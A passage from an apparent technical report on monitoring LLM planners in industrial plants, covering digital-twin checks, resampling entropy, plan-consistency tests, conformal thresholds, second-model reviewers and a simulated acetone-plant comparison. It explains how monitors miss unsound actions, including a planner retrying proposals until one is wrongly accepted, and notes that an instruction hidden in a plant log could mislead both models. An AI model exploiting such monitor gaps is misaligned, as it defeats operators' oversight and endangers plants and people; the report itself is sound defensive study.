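In 15 trials with simulated attacks added to the readings, the system, which uses TimesFM for forecasting, predicted eight breaches and prevented five. Of the versions with other forecasting networks, LSTM predicted four breaches and prevented all of them, while TCN predicted six and prevented two. However, a breach counted as "prevented" if the forecast fell below 1,000 mm after the subtraction, and no test on a plant or plant simulation confirmed the result.

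In each of eight trials, the monitor had to choose one of the LLM's three proposals, so it had to reject 16 of the 24, however good they were. Gopali and colleagues say that the LLM sometimes proposed adding water to a tank that was about to overflow, but they don't give a count.

The comparison with no action adds almost nothing in this system. The formula lowers every point of the forecast for any drain, so draining can never come out worse than doing nothing. Only adding water can, and a simple range check already forbids that. The rule also doesn't prevent excessive draining. Draining at the maximum rate of 60 mm per step for 24 steps would remove 1,440 mm, more than the tank contains, and the rule would favour it because only the highest forecast level counts. The comparison is useful only if the monitor's model includes harmful side effects of actions. Gopali and colleagues suggest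 replacing the straight-line subtraction with a calibrated plant simulator.

### Wrong readings and wrong models

A twin starts from instrument readings. Suppose the tank's gauge reads 15 percentage points too low. The twin predicts a peak of 80% without an action and 86% with it, a loss of 0.15, so T4 accepts the action. The real peaks are 95% without the action and 101% with it, so the tank overflows. A gauge that read 15 points too high would cause false blocks. In either case, the calculated loss is right because the error shifts both runs equally, but the check against the limit is wrong.

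A wider safety margin helps only if it is larger than the error. If the monitor blocked every action with a predicted peak above 85%, it would prevent this overflow, but with an accurate gauge it would also block every sound action that peaks between 85% and 100%. The 1.2 bar error of OperAItor's faulty pressure sensor is larger than the gap between normal pressure and the first interlock, so a margin wide enough to cover it would block every action even at normal pressure. Vyas and Mercangöz did not test the effect of such errors, because their twin copied the simulator's true state and used the same equations.

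In a real plant the equations will also be somewhat wrong. If the model underestimates an action's effect, the monitor misses unsound actions, and if it overestimates the effect, it blocks sound ones. Suppose the errors in the predicted peak are random, with a standard deviation of four percentage points. One action would really fill the tank to 103%, and another to a harmless 92%. The probabilities of a wrong verdict are then:

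| Monitor refuses predicted peaks above | 103% action accepted (missed action) | 92% action refused (false block) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23% | 2% |
| 95% | 2% | 23% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 69% |

Widening the margin reduces missed actions but increases false blocks, whereas a better model reduces both. With a standard deviation of two points and a 95% threshold, the probability of a false block falls from 23% to 7%, and the probability of a missed action falls to less than 0.01%.

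Retries make an inaccurate model more dangerous. If the planner submits four different unsound actions that would each fill the tank to 103%, and the prediction errors are independent, the monitor has a 64% chance of accepting at least one at the 100% threshold. The planner can cause this without intending to, by proposing actions until the model wrongly predicts that one is safe.

Predictive safety filters deal with model errors by tightening the limits more for later predictions, which are less certain. In the tank example, lowering the limit from 1,000 to 970 litres would reduce the permitted inlet flow from 85 to 70 litres a minute. But Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even minor deviations from the model assumptions can make a filter fail. They add a second calculation that penalises exceeding the limits instead of forbidding it. This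 calculation therefore always has a solution, and it steers the plant back towards states in which the original filter works.

Another approach is to avoid conditions that the model doesn't know well. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, train several neural networks on the same data and measure how much their predictions differ. For a single variable, their certainty measure is

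$$G = \frac{\text{variance from random noise}}{\text{variance from random noise} + \text{variance between the networks}}.$$

If the noise has a variance of 1 and the variance between the networks is 0.25, $G$ is 0.8. If the variance between the networks rises to 9, $G$ falls to 0.1. The filter only allows plans that stay where $G$, averaged over all variables, is above a chosen threshold. In simulated benchmarks, this made exploration substantially safer than with earlier neural-network filters, which did not account for the risk of trusting the model where it had little data. However, faults in a plant create unfamiliar conditions, so the filter may block or alter sound actions most often during a fault, when the plant needs corrective action.

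### Harm after the horizon

Without a planner, 18 of OperAItor's 20 scenarios led to a plant stop when the faults persisted, and in nine the stop came more than 30 minutes after the first fault. Harmful actions can take as long to show their effect. When the reactor's hydrogen vent lost capacity, planners without a simulation check repeatedly cut production and changed the pressure setpoint. The drum under the column ran low about four hours into the run, after the original fault had ended.

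T4 can miss such slow harm. If an action raises the tank's level by 0.25 percentage points a minute, the level goes from 60% to 67.5% within the horizon. The loss is 0.19 of the margin, so T4 accepts the action, and the tank overflows after 160 minutes. Cutting the allowed loss to 0.1 would block this action, but also every action that causes a harmless temporary rise of more than four points above the normal level.

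A longer horizon would also reduce the number of harmful actions the monitor misses, but it can cause false blocks because the twin assumes that present faults will last and that nobody will intervene, which becomes less realistic with every simulated hour. A short horizon can cause false blocks too if the monitor requires full recovery within that time, because it would then reject a good remedy that takes 40 minutes.

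A predictive safety filter would accept the slow filling at first, because the inlet could still be closed after 30 minutes. It would intervene later, when further delay would make an overflow unavoidable. A monitor that only refuses proposals can't intervene once it has accepted the action.

### Slow simulations and unknown faults

The twin's prediction starts from a copy of the plant's state, but the real plant keeps changing while the simulation runs. In OperAItor's later set of runs with GPT-5 nano, simulation took about 117 of the 147 minutes of total decision time, and the average decision took about two minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant during each decision, so the delay did no harm. In a real plant, an action might be safe when the simulation starts and unsafe when it ends, which would make it a missed action. If the tank's level is rising by one point a minute,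 two extra points of safety margin would cover a two-minute delay but cause more false blocks. A sound action that arrives too late has the same effect as a false block, and extra margin would not prevent that.

A twin can also test an action only against faults that someone has modelled, as Vyas and colleagues acknowledge in *From Detection to Action*. If the tank has a leak that isn't in the twin, the twin may predict a safe level for heating while the real tank runs low, and the monitor misses an unsound action. If the main pump has failed but is still running in the twin, starting the standby pump would seem to double the flow, and the monitor might wrongly block it. Widening the margin makes that false block more likely and does little to catch the unsound heating, since the predicted level may be far from any limit.

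The monitor can still detect some of these errors after it has accepted an action. In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues recommend comparing the plant's predicted and actual behavior while a slow action is under way. If the twin predicted a level of 70% after ten minutes and the gauge shows 62%, then the gauge or the model is wrong, or the plant has a fault that the twin doesn't include. The monitor should then call an operator and stop using the twin's predictions to accept actions.

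## Resampling the planner and asking a second model

Rules, diagrams and simulations miss whatever their makers didn't know or include about the plant. A monitor can also check the planner's own output. It can ask the planner the same question several times, compare each plan with the one before, or show the plan to a second language model. These checks produce a score for how suspect a plan is, so someone has to choose the threshold at which the monitor blocks it.

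### Ten answers to one question

Suppose the planner proposes to open the mixing tank's drain. Before anything moves, the monitor sends the same prompt nine more times. Six of the ten samples open the drain and four hold. Entropy turns this disagreement into a number:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i = -(0.6\log_2 0.6 + 0.4\log_2 0.4) \approx 0.97 \text{ bits}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of samples that propose action $i$. The entropy is 0 when all ten agree, 0.47 bits when they split nine to one, and 1 bit when they split evenly between two actions. At 0.97 bits the planner is choosing between two actions almost at random, so the monitor should hold and call an operator.

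Ten samples give only a rough estimate. A planner that would hold one time in ten still gives ten identical answers in 35% of batches ($0.9^{10}$). Entropy can also be low when the proposal is bad. If the original plan opens the drain and the nine repeats all hold, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, even though the plan awaiting approval differs from all nine repeats. The monitor should also check whether the proposal matches the majority.

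If the planner's samples split evenly between two equally good standby pumps, the entropy is also 1 bit, so the monitor needs some plant knowledge in the form of a list of interchangeable actions.

Entropy and variance can rank two sets of numerical samples, such as proposed temperatures, in opposite orders. If four samples propose 55 °C and four propose 65 °C, the variance is 25 and the entropy is 1 bit. If the eight samples are 56, 57, 58, 59, 61, 62, 63 and 64 °C, the variance falls to 7.5 but the entropy rises to 3 bits. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, prefer entropy for robots because a robot may have several good ways to grasp an object, but each sample should clearly belong to one of them. For a heater, two clear but incompatible targets may be worse than a small scatter, so a plant should probably use both measures.

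Römer and colleagues sampled between 30 and 256 action sequences at each decision, sorted the actions into bins and added up the entropies over recent decisions. They tested this on five tasks, including stacking blocks and folding a rope into a pretzel shape. The entropy score detected 76% to 100% of failed runs, depending on the task, but raised a false alarm in 36% to 57% of successful ones. Raising an alarm only when the robot's camera images also looked unfamiliar cut the average false-alarm rate from about 44% to 35%, with almost no loss of detection. A plant could not let a monitor with these error rates block actions by itself, but it might use the score to decide which plans to check more closely.

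### When all ten samples are wrong

If the tank's level gauge is stuck at 80%, every prompt contains the false reading, and the planner may propose heating a nearly empty tank in all ten samples, which gives an entropy of zero. *The Hot Mess of AI* calls this kind of consistent error bias, and resampling doesn't measure it.

Suppose six of a shift's ten unsound plans come from false readings or wrong entries in the knowledge graph, and the other four are random slips. Resampling might catch the four slips, but it would miss the other six however many samples the monitor drew. An operator who saw "10 out of 10 agree" might even trust those six plans more.

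The monitor can reword the prompt instead of repeating it. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tested this on robots that follow written instructions and found that disagreement between rewordings was the only one of its signals that was informative from the first replanning step. Rewording can expose a planner whose output depends on how the prompt happens to be phrased, but it doesn't help with the stuck gauge, because the gauge reading in the prompt stays the same.

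### Comparing each plan with the one before

A planner that looks several minutes ahead produces overlapping plans. If each plan covers $K$ steps and the plant carries out $H$ of them before the next plan arrives, two successive plans share $K-H$ steps. Suppose the tank's planner sets heater targets five minutes ahead and replans every minute:

| | 10:00 | 10:01 | 10:02 | 10:03 | 10:04 | 10:05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
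| Plan made at 10:00 | 60 °C | 60 °C | 62 °C | 62 °C | 62 °C | |
| Plan made at 10:01 | | 60 °C | 58 °C | 58 °C | 58 °C | 58 °C |

The plans share four minutes and differ by an average of 3 °C over them. This comparison needs no extra calls to the planner.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, developed the idea for robots under the name statistical temporal action consistency. They drew a batch of samples at each decision, because a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side may reasonably plan to go left in one sample and right in the next. They then measured the statistical distance between the overlapping parts of successive batches. The monitor added up these distances over the run and raised an alarm when the total passed the 95th percentile of totals from successful runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*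 (2026), a later account of the method, compares a working policy to an accurate internal model of the world. As long as that model is accurate, the actions planned earlier still fit at the next moment.

The first results were good, but Römer and colleagues got much worse ones when they tested the method again:

| Task | Tested by | Failed runs detected | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
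| Closing a box (simulated) | Agia and colleagues | 99% | 6% |
| Pushing a chair (real robot, 20 runs) | Agia and colleagues | 80% | 10% |
| Pushing a chair | Römer and colleagues | 100% | 25% |
| Folding a rope | Römer and colleagues | 69% | 36% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | Römer and colleagues | 49% | 7% |
| Stacking blocks | Römer and colleagues | 35% | 4% |
| Sorting blocks | Römer and colleagues | 9% | 14% |

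The two groups ran slightly different tests. Römer and colleagues added up only recent distances and averaged their results over several thresholds, and they were promoting a rival method. Their explanation is still plausible. Most of their tasks allow several good approaches, and when the robot commits to one, its plans change sharply even though nothing is wrong. A plant planner's output would change in the same way when it settles on one of two standby pumps.

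Even in the original tests, Agia and colleagues detected only 44% of failures in which the robot failed steadily, for example by stalling or confidently following a wrong plan. As with the sticking gauge, a planner with a consistent wrong belief tends to keep producing the same plan.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) simplified the comparison to one sample per decision. The method divides the difference between plans by the range of the planned movement, because a small mismatch matters more during slow, precise work. It then smooths the result over time, because successful robots also replan occasionally and only persistent replanning suggests a failure. The researchers tested two robot models on six real tasks and measured each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 if some threshold catches every failure without a false alarm. The simplified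 method scored between 0.60 and 1.00 and beat the version that uses batches of samples in nine of the twelve combinations of task and model. On simulated tasks, the batch version was slightly better with one robot model and much worse with the other.

Some monitors score highly simply because failed runs last longer. A failing robot often keeps trying until time runs out, so its run accumulates more disagreement. In 500 simulated runs, *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* found that a consistency score summed over the whole run separated failures from successes perfectly, but it attributes such results to run length. It recommends comparing only the runs still under way at a given step. Römer and colleagues also found that running totals detect failures late, and mainly by run length. A planner in a plant may run for weeks without a natural end, and a total that only grows will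 eventually cross any fixed threshold.

### Justified reversals and slow drift

Changing a plan can be the right response to new information. *When Plans Change, Remember* (2026) measures the same mismatch between overlapping plans, but treats a large value as a sign that the robot has seen something new. Either interpretation can be correct, so the monitor has to check whether new information from the plant justified the reversal.

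To judge a reversal, the monitor should compare the current reading with the one the earlier plan predicted. Suppose the planner opens the inlet and expects the level to rise from 40% to 50% in five minutes. If it does, the change is no reason to close the inlet early. If the level is still 40%, the planner has a good reason to close the inlet and ask someone to look for a leak or a stuck valve, even though the reading has not changed. The monitor should count a reversal as suspicious only if the readings are within normal fluctuation of what the earlier plan predicted.

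Slow drift is the opposite problem, since each change is too small to look like a reversal. A cumulative-sum test, a standard tool of industrial quality control, can detect it:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + d_t - k), \qquad \text{alarm if } S_t > h$$

In the tank example, $d_t$ is the amount by which the newest plan raises the batch's target temperature, $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation, and $h$ is the alarm level. With $k$ at 0.1 °C and $h$ at 2 °C, if the planner raises the target by 0.3 °C in every plan, $S$ grows by 0.2 °C each time and passes $h$ at the eleventh plan, when the target has moved by 3.3 °C. A monitor that only refused single changes of more than 1 °C would never react to this drift. An isolated rise of 0.9 °C lifts $S$ to 0.8 °C, and $S$ returns to zero after eight plans that leave the target unchanged. A second sum with the sign of $d_t$ reversed detects downward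 drift.

Subtracting $k$ and stopping at zero keep the sum low while the planner is steady, which avoids the problem with totals that only grow. The test can't distinguish justified drift from unjustified drift. It would also raise an alarm when a planner compensates for a slowly cooling feed, so the monitor should ask the operator about an alarm before refusing an action.

The same test could have helped in the RISE kiln trial if the kiln had two humidity sensors. If $d_t$ were the difference between their readings, the effect of a gradual fault in one sensor would accumulate long before any single difference looked alarming.

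### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

Entropy, plan mismatch and a reviewer's rating all need a threshold. Conformal calibration uses past cases to set one that limits false blocks. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply a version of this method to scores that fall as an output looks less safe. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time the score drops below the threshold.

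To calibrate it, someone collects $n$ cases known to be sound and counts, for each possible threshold, the number $m$ of those cases that would have set off an alarm. The rule is to choose the highest threshold for which

$$\frac{m+1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. The added 1 allows for the next, unseen case. With 999 sound cases and a limit of 1%, the threshold may misjudge at most nine of them.

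For a limit of one in 10,000, the plant needs at least 9,999 sound calibration cases, because even a threshold that misjudges none of them must satisfy $1/(n+1) \le 1/10{,}000$. With fewer cases, no useful threshold meets this condition. With exactly 9,999, the least convincing sound case alone sets the threshold. Seligmann and colleagues had the same problem with only 20 successful runs and a limit of 5%. They warn that one outlier among the 20 can move the threshold so far that the detector misses many failures.

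The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the plant might have collected. With 9,999 cases and no tied scores, about 37% of such sets ($0.9999^{9{,}999}$) give a monitor whose true false-block rate is above one in 10,000. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter rule that keeps the rate below the limit with a chosen probability. For 95% confidence, any rule of this kind would need about 30,000 sound cases with no false alarms.

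Both rules assume exchangeability, which means that future cases come from the same mixture as the calibration cases, in no special order. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) states the same condition. The tank's planner produces 9,999 plans in about 21 shifts, but if those shifts are calm, the plans will be nearly identical and include few faults. A pump failure, a new recipe or an update to the planner can then make sound plans look suspicious, and the false-block rate may rise just when operators need help.

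The effect of a limit also depends on whether it applies to a whole sequence or to each plan. Schirmer and colleagues limit the chance of an alarm anywhere in a sequence. A plant that treats each shift as one sequence would need 9,999 sound shifts, or about nine years of operation at three shifts a day. If the plant instead applies the limit to each plan, a 5% limit allows about 24 false blocks per shift.

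*FailureSpot* (2026) refines the threshold for robots by letting it vary with time, because the failure score rises and falls even during a successful run. The tank could have separate thresholds for filling, heating and draining, but each would need its own calibration cases.

Calibration on sound cases also promises nothing about missed actions. A monitor that refused one plan in 10,000 at random would meet the limit perfectly and be useless. A score can even rank plans well and still catch very little at a strict limit. Suppose the scores of sound and unsound plans follow two bell curves of equal width, two standard deviations apart. A random unsound plan then looks more suspicious than a random sound one 92% of the time, but detection depends heavily on the limit:

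| Limit on false blocks | Fewest sound calibration cases | Unsound plans caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 88% |
| 5% | 19 | 64% |
| 1% | 99 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 4% |

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) credits PrefixGuard, an earlier monitor for AI agents, with showing that good ranking did not guarantee useful alerts at low false-alarm rates in practice.

### What the CRC Monitor achieved

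Schirmer and colleagues' monitor is known as the CRC Monitor, after conformal risk control. They tested it on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems and on harmful chatbot output, using scores from a separate verifier model. A competing method, e-valuator, learns a statistical model of the scores for every step. The CRC Monitor, which uses a single threshold, detected about as many failures as e-valuator in most tests and detected them earlier, and its average false-alarm rate stayed within the limit.

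*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the work, reports results with false alarms limited to 20%. The CRC Monitor caught about 80% of the wrong solutions from a small Mistral model and 75% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5. It caught 99.5% of harmful outputs in one dataset, where the verifier was trained specifically for the task. In another dataset, where the verifier was a general-purpose safety model, it caught only 32%, while e-valuator caught 54%.

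With a limit of 20%, the tank's monitor could block about 94 of the 470 sound plans in a shift. These results therefore support the calibration method but provide little evidence about detection at the false-alarm rates a plant would want. They do give a reason to use a second model, because detection at a 30% limit fell from over 90% to around 50% when Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier's score with the probabilities that the Mistral model had assigned to its own words.

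### A second language model as reviewer

A reviewer model receives the plan, the current readings and the relevant procedures. It either accepts or refuses the plan and gives a reason, or returns a rating that the monitor compares with a calibrated threshold. Its main advantage is general knowledge. Given the tank's contents, a reviewer might have stopped the earlier plan to heat acetone past its boiling point, which no rule forbade.

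The reviewer needs the planner's reasons to detect when a step contradicts its stated purpose, but a well-written wrong diagnosis may mislead it. The monitor could request one verdict without the reasons and another with them. The reviewer should be able to add refusals but not cancel one issued by a fixed rule, because an instruction hidden in a plant log could mislead both models.

Agia and colleagues showed that a reviewer's accuracy depends heavily on its input. They used GPT-4o to judge whether a robot was failing to close a box. It labeled every run a failure, including the successful ones, when given single images, but detected 77% of the failures with 9% false alarms when given video. It took 14 seconds on average to respond, which would be too slow to stop a robot from knocking something over but acceptable for a planner that submits one plan a minute.

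If reviews are slow or expensive, a simpler check can select the plans that need one. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that compares a robot's observations with a store of normal ones and calls a language model only when it finds nothing similar. The fast check ran 20 times a second, and the controller kept several safe escape routes open while the language model ran. A plant could likewise hold its current setpoints during a review, if that is safe.

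There is still little evidence that LLMs review plans well. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues rated a study of LLM-based plan verification for robots as having a high risk of bias. That category consists of preprints and early work with narrow tests, unquantified claims or no independent standard of correctness.

### Different models, same mistakes

A reviewer helps most when it is right on the occasions when the planner is wrong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often this holds for LLM judges that choose the better of two answers. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five open models with two styles of prompt each. The judges' errors had an average correlation $\bar\rho$ of 0.206, so the panel carried roughly the information of

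$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{10}{1+9\times 0.206} \approx 3.5$$

independent judges.

The strongest models' errors overlapped more. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain this, because adjusting for it left the correlation among the leading models almost unchanged on the main dataset.

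To see what this could mean for a monitor, suppose that the planner and the reviewer each judge whether a plan is sound, with error rates $p$ and $q$ and an error correlation of $\rho$. They are both wrong with probability

$$pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}.$$

With a planner that errs 8% of the time and figures like those of Hossain and colleagues for the reviewers, the results are:

| Reviewer | Error rate | Correlation with planner | Unsound plans missed | Sound plans blocked |
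|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and fully independent (imaginary) | 8% | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| Strong, from another provider | 8% | 0.56 | 60% | 4% |
| Weaker open model | 34% | 0.07 | 45% | 33% |

The strong reviewer would miss 60% of unsound plans, compared with the 8% expected if its errors were independent of the planner's. The weaker reviewer would catch more because its mistakes differ from the planner's, but it would also block a third of the sound plans. These estimates come from judging pairs of answers, so the real numbers for reviewing plant actions will differ.

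The usual response is to choose a reviewer from a different model family. An earlier paper, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), gave this some support. It found that models from the same developer or with the same base architecture shared more errors, though accurate models shared more errors in general. The benefit had almost disappeared among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, where the correlation was 0.42 between models from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Mixing strong and weak models raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time on the main dataset, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. The mixed panel did better only on a second dataset.

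Switching to a very different kind of model may not be enough either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable, and suggests that alternative architectures may not restore diversity. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one judging model of a different type. The paper acknowledges that some of these shared errors may instead reflect unclear instructions or disagreement among the human raters.

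Giving the reviewer different information is more promising. If the planner reads only the tank's level gauge and the reviewer also sees the flow meters, the reviewer has a chance to notice that the gauge is stuck. If both read only the gauge, the reviewer has almost no chance of noticing, even if the two models come from different companies. Hossain and colleagues did not test this. The closest evidence comes from Agia and colleagues, who combined their consistency check, which sees only planned actions, with a model that watches video of the robot. On steady failures, detection rose from 44% to 93%, while false alarms increased by seven percentage points. The two detectors also differed in method, so the gain can't be attributed to the different information alone.

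Giving the second model different information won't correct an error that both models learned in training. If both wrongly classify a cleaning agent as safe to heat, data from another flow meter won't correct that. A plant can measure how often the models share such errors by preparing unsound plans that resemble its planner's real mistakes and counting how many the second model accepts. Using plans with errors that only a human would make would overstate the second model's reliability.

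## Five monitors compared on one simulated chemical plant

Vyas and Mercangöz ran five monitors on OperAItor's simulated acetone plant, with the same faults each time, and counted how often production stopped. The tests of individual checks don't show which one to choose for a plant, because they used different planners on different tasks, from tank levels to airline bookings.

### The plant and its 20 fault scenarios

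The simulated plant takes in about 6 tonnes of isopropanol an hour and produces about 4 tonnes of acetone. The reactor also makes hydrogen, which leaves through a vent. In the distillation column, acetone vapour rises to the top, condenses and collects in a drum. Part of this liquid leaves as product. A pump returns the rest, called reflux, to the top of the column, where it keeps the temperature down and the product pure. Five pumps each have a standby that starts only on command.

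Ten scenarios have one fault, seven have two and three have three. The first fault always begins at minute 10. Vyas and Mercangöz first ran every scenario with no planner and left the faults in place to find out when the plant would stop. In the tests, they removed the faults ten minutes after that time. The planner therefore had to keep the plant running past when it would otherwise have stopped, and for at least an hour after the last fault ended.

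| Type of scenario | Number | Plant stop with no planner | What a planner could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed pump, alone or with slower faults | 8 | Minute 17 to 81 | Start the standby pump |
| Slow fault in the reactor's pressure control | 3 | Minute 177 to 198 | Keep reactor and column in balance until the fault ends |
| Loss of condenser cooling, alone or with other faults | 4 | Minute 19 to 23 | No single action tested was enough |
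| Leaking drum, alone or with another fault | 3 | Minute 46 to 47 | Save liquid in the drum until the leak ends |
| Other reactor faults | 2 | None | Nothing to prevent |

Without a planner, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. This baseline is easy to beat because nobody responded to the alarms in those runs. A human operator or a simple automatic rule would start a standby pump. Such a rule could probably have prevented most of the eight stops in the first row without a language model, since the other faults in those scenarios would have ended long before they stopped the plant. The comparison with no planner therefore provides little evidence about whether a plant needs one, but the comparison between monitors can still be useful.

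### Five configurations and 500 runs

Every proposal first had to pass the executability check, which tests only whether the plant can carry out the command. The five configurations then differed in what they did next:

- **No further check:** the first executable proposal went ahead.
- **LLM judge:** a second call to the planner's own model decided whether the proposal addressed the fault, moved the plant in the right direction, avoided its limits and was proportionate.
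- **Digital twin:** a 30-minute simulation looked for a proposal that would fully restore operation. If none did, the monitor used the best one that improved on doing nothing.
- **Gates T0–T3:** fixed rules tested the planner's evidence, stated hazard, authority and procedure.
- **Gates T0–T4:** the same rules, plus a simulation of the consequences.

If the planner used up its four attempts, the judge and the gates sent no new command.

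Vyas and Mercangöz used four small language models as planners: OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and the open models Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B (8, 7 and 3 billion parameters). GPT-5 nano ran on two schedules. With repeated decisions, it could act every five minutes while the software detected a fault. With event-driven decisions, it acted once when a fault appeared and again only after a new top-priority alarm or pump failure. The open models used only the event-driven schedule. Vyas and Mercangöz tested each of the five combinations of model and schedule with each of five monitors in 20 scenarios, for a total of 500 runs.

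The numbers of plant stops, out of 20, were:

| Model and schedule | No further check | LLM judge | Digital twin | Gates T0–T3 | Gates T0–T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, event-driven | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, event-driven | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, event-driven | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, event-driven | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

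### Where the monitor made a difference

Thirteen of the 20 event-driven results are exactly seven stops, probably because most configurations could not handle the seven scenarios with a condenser failure or a leaking drum. For the four condenser failures, Vyas and Mercangöz simulated a catalogue of single actions and found none that kept the plant within limits. A combination of actions might have worked, but a monitor can only approve actions that the planner proposes. Mistral's seven stops in every configuration suggest that it solved the other scenarios without help and that no monitor prevented it from doing so.

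There were more faulty proposals for the monitors to catch when GPT-5 nano made repeated decisions. The plant stopped nine times without a further check, five times with either the digital twin or gates T0–T3, and eleven times with the judge. According to Vyas and Mercangöz, the judge approved some proposals that led to trips and refused others that could have helped the plant recover. It was the same model as the planner and had no simulation to correct it, so it may well have made the same errors about the plant.

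On the event-driven schedule, GPT-5 nano stopped the plant without a further check only seven times, possibly because it made fewer decisions and so had fewer chances to do harm. But this schedule also used fixed rules to diagnose faults, where the repeated schedule used an LLM, and it gave the planner clearer feedback after a refusal. The study can't separate these effects.

Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, improved most. Gates T0–T3 cut its stops from 13 to seven, but much of this improvement can't have come from blocking bad actions, because the unchecked planner did nothing in the four scenarios with a single failed pump. With the gates, it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes, so the required record, the feedback or some other part of the gate configuration must have prompted it to act.

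Qwen3 8B had one more stop with gates T0–T3 than with no further check. The extra stop might be due to a false block or an unlucky run.

Adding a simulation to the gates didn't help much either. The T0–T4 configuration had more stops than T0–T3 with GPT-5 nano on both schedules and with Llama, the same number with Mistral, and one fewer with Qwen. This is surprising because the simulation was perfect. One possible explanation is that T4 can block an action that would delay a trip without preventing it.

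### The leaking drum and the restricted vent

In the drum-leak case described earlier, the unchecked planner, GPT-5 nano, lowered the drum's level setpoint. This made the controller withdraw more product, though the command may have looked helpful because it brought the target closer to the falling level. As a result, the plant stop moved from about minute 46 to minute 23. The leak began at minute 10, so the time between the leak and the stop fell from about 36 minutes to 13.

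The remedy chosen with the digital twin was to lower production and raise the temperature setpoint at the top of the column. The higher setpoint helped because it makes the controller pump back less reflux, which leaves more liquid in the drum. Neither setting is obviously connected to a leak, so a check on the drum alone would not have found them.

The restricted hydrogen vent fault developed more slowly, with the vent losing most of its capacity over ten minutes. With no planner, the plant would have stopped at about minute 178. GPT-5 nano cut production both with no further check and with the judge, which is a sensible response to high pressure because less feed means less hydrogen. At first it worked, and the plant was still running when the fault ended at about minute 188. But the cuts, together with changes to the pressure setpoint, had upset the balance between the reactor and the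 column, and the drum ran low. The plant stopped at about minute 237 in one run and minute 246 in the other.

The planner kept the plant running through the original fault, but its remedy then stopped the plant. With a digital-twin check, the plant ran for the whole test. None of the five monitors compared a proposal with the planner's earlier ones, so the study doesn't show whether checking the history of cuts would also have caught the problem.

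Giving the planner better information was not a reliable substitute for checking its actions. In a smaller experiment, Vyas and Mercangöz repeated six scenarios that had gone wrong, adding material such as an operating manual or a description of the control loops to the prompt. Even with the plant's knowledge graph available, at most four of the 12 runs with each version of the prompt avoided a stop. Both GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini sometimes kept proposing more reflux while the drum was draining, even though the prompt included the drum's level.

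### Two percentages that are not error rates

Vyas and Mercangöz warn that refusal counts alone can't rank the monitors. Gates T0–T3 blocked 12 of 20 prepared inadmissible proposals, but Vyas and Mercangöz explicitly reject the conclusion that the gates miss 40% of unsound actions. Similarly, the digital twin accepted only 3% of GPT-5 nano's first proposals on the repeated schedule, but this isn't a false-block rate and doesn't show that the twin blocks almost everything.

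The gates' score of 12 blocked out of 20 unsound proposals depends on which proposals were prepared for the test. Four of the 12 tried to bypass a protective function, which the gates always forbid. The gates would presumably have blocked all 20 if every proposal had been such an attempt, and might have blocked almost none if all had been harmful setpoint changes with flawless records. Estimating the missed-action rate would require unsound proposals in the proportions that a real planner produces. The test can't be used to estimate the false-block rate either, because the 20 good records, all of which the gates accepted, were prepared automatically, and a real planner's records contain mistakes.

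The 3% includes only first proposals that were expected to bring full recovery, and the monitor could still use some of the others later as the best available option. Some of the other 97% were surely harmful and rightly refused, but nobody sorted the refused proposals into sound and unsound ones.

Vyas and Mercangöz have published the simulator and the records of every run, including the planner's requests and the gates' decisions. A researcher could still carry out each refused request in the simulator and count how many would have helped.

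### How much one run per scenario can show

Each combination of model, schedule, monitor and scenario ran once. To see how much this matters, suppose two monitors are equally good. In any scenario where only one of them ends in a plant stop, chance decides which one. GPT-5 nano's nine unchecked stops and five stops with the digital twin differ in at least four scenarios. Even if all four favoured the twin, equally good monitors would produce a split that lopsided with probability

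$$2 \times 0.5^4 = 12.5\%.$$

For Llama's drop from 13 stops to 7, the figure is at best $2 \times 0.5^6 \approx 3\%$. The table contains 20 comparisons between a check and no further check, so even this result is only suggestive, and differences of one or two stops are very weak evidence.

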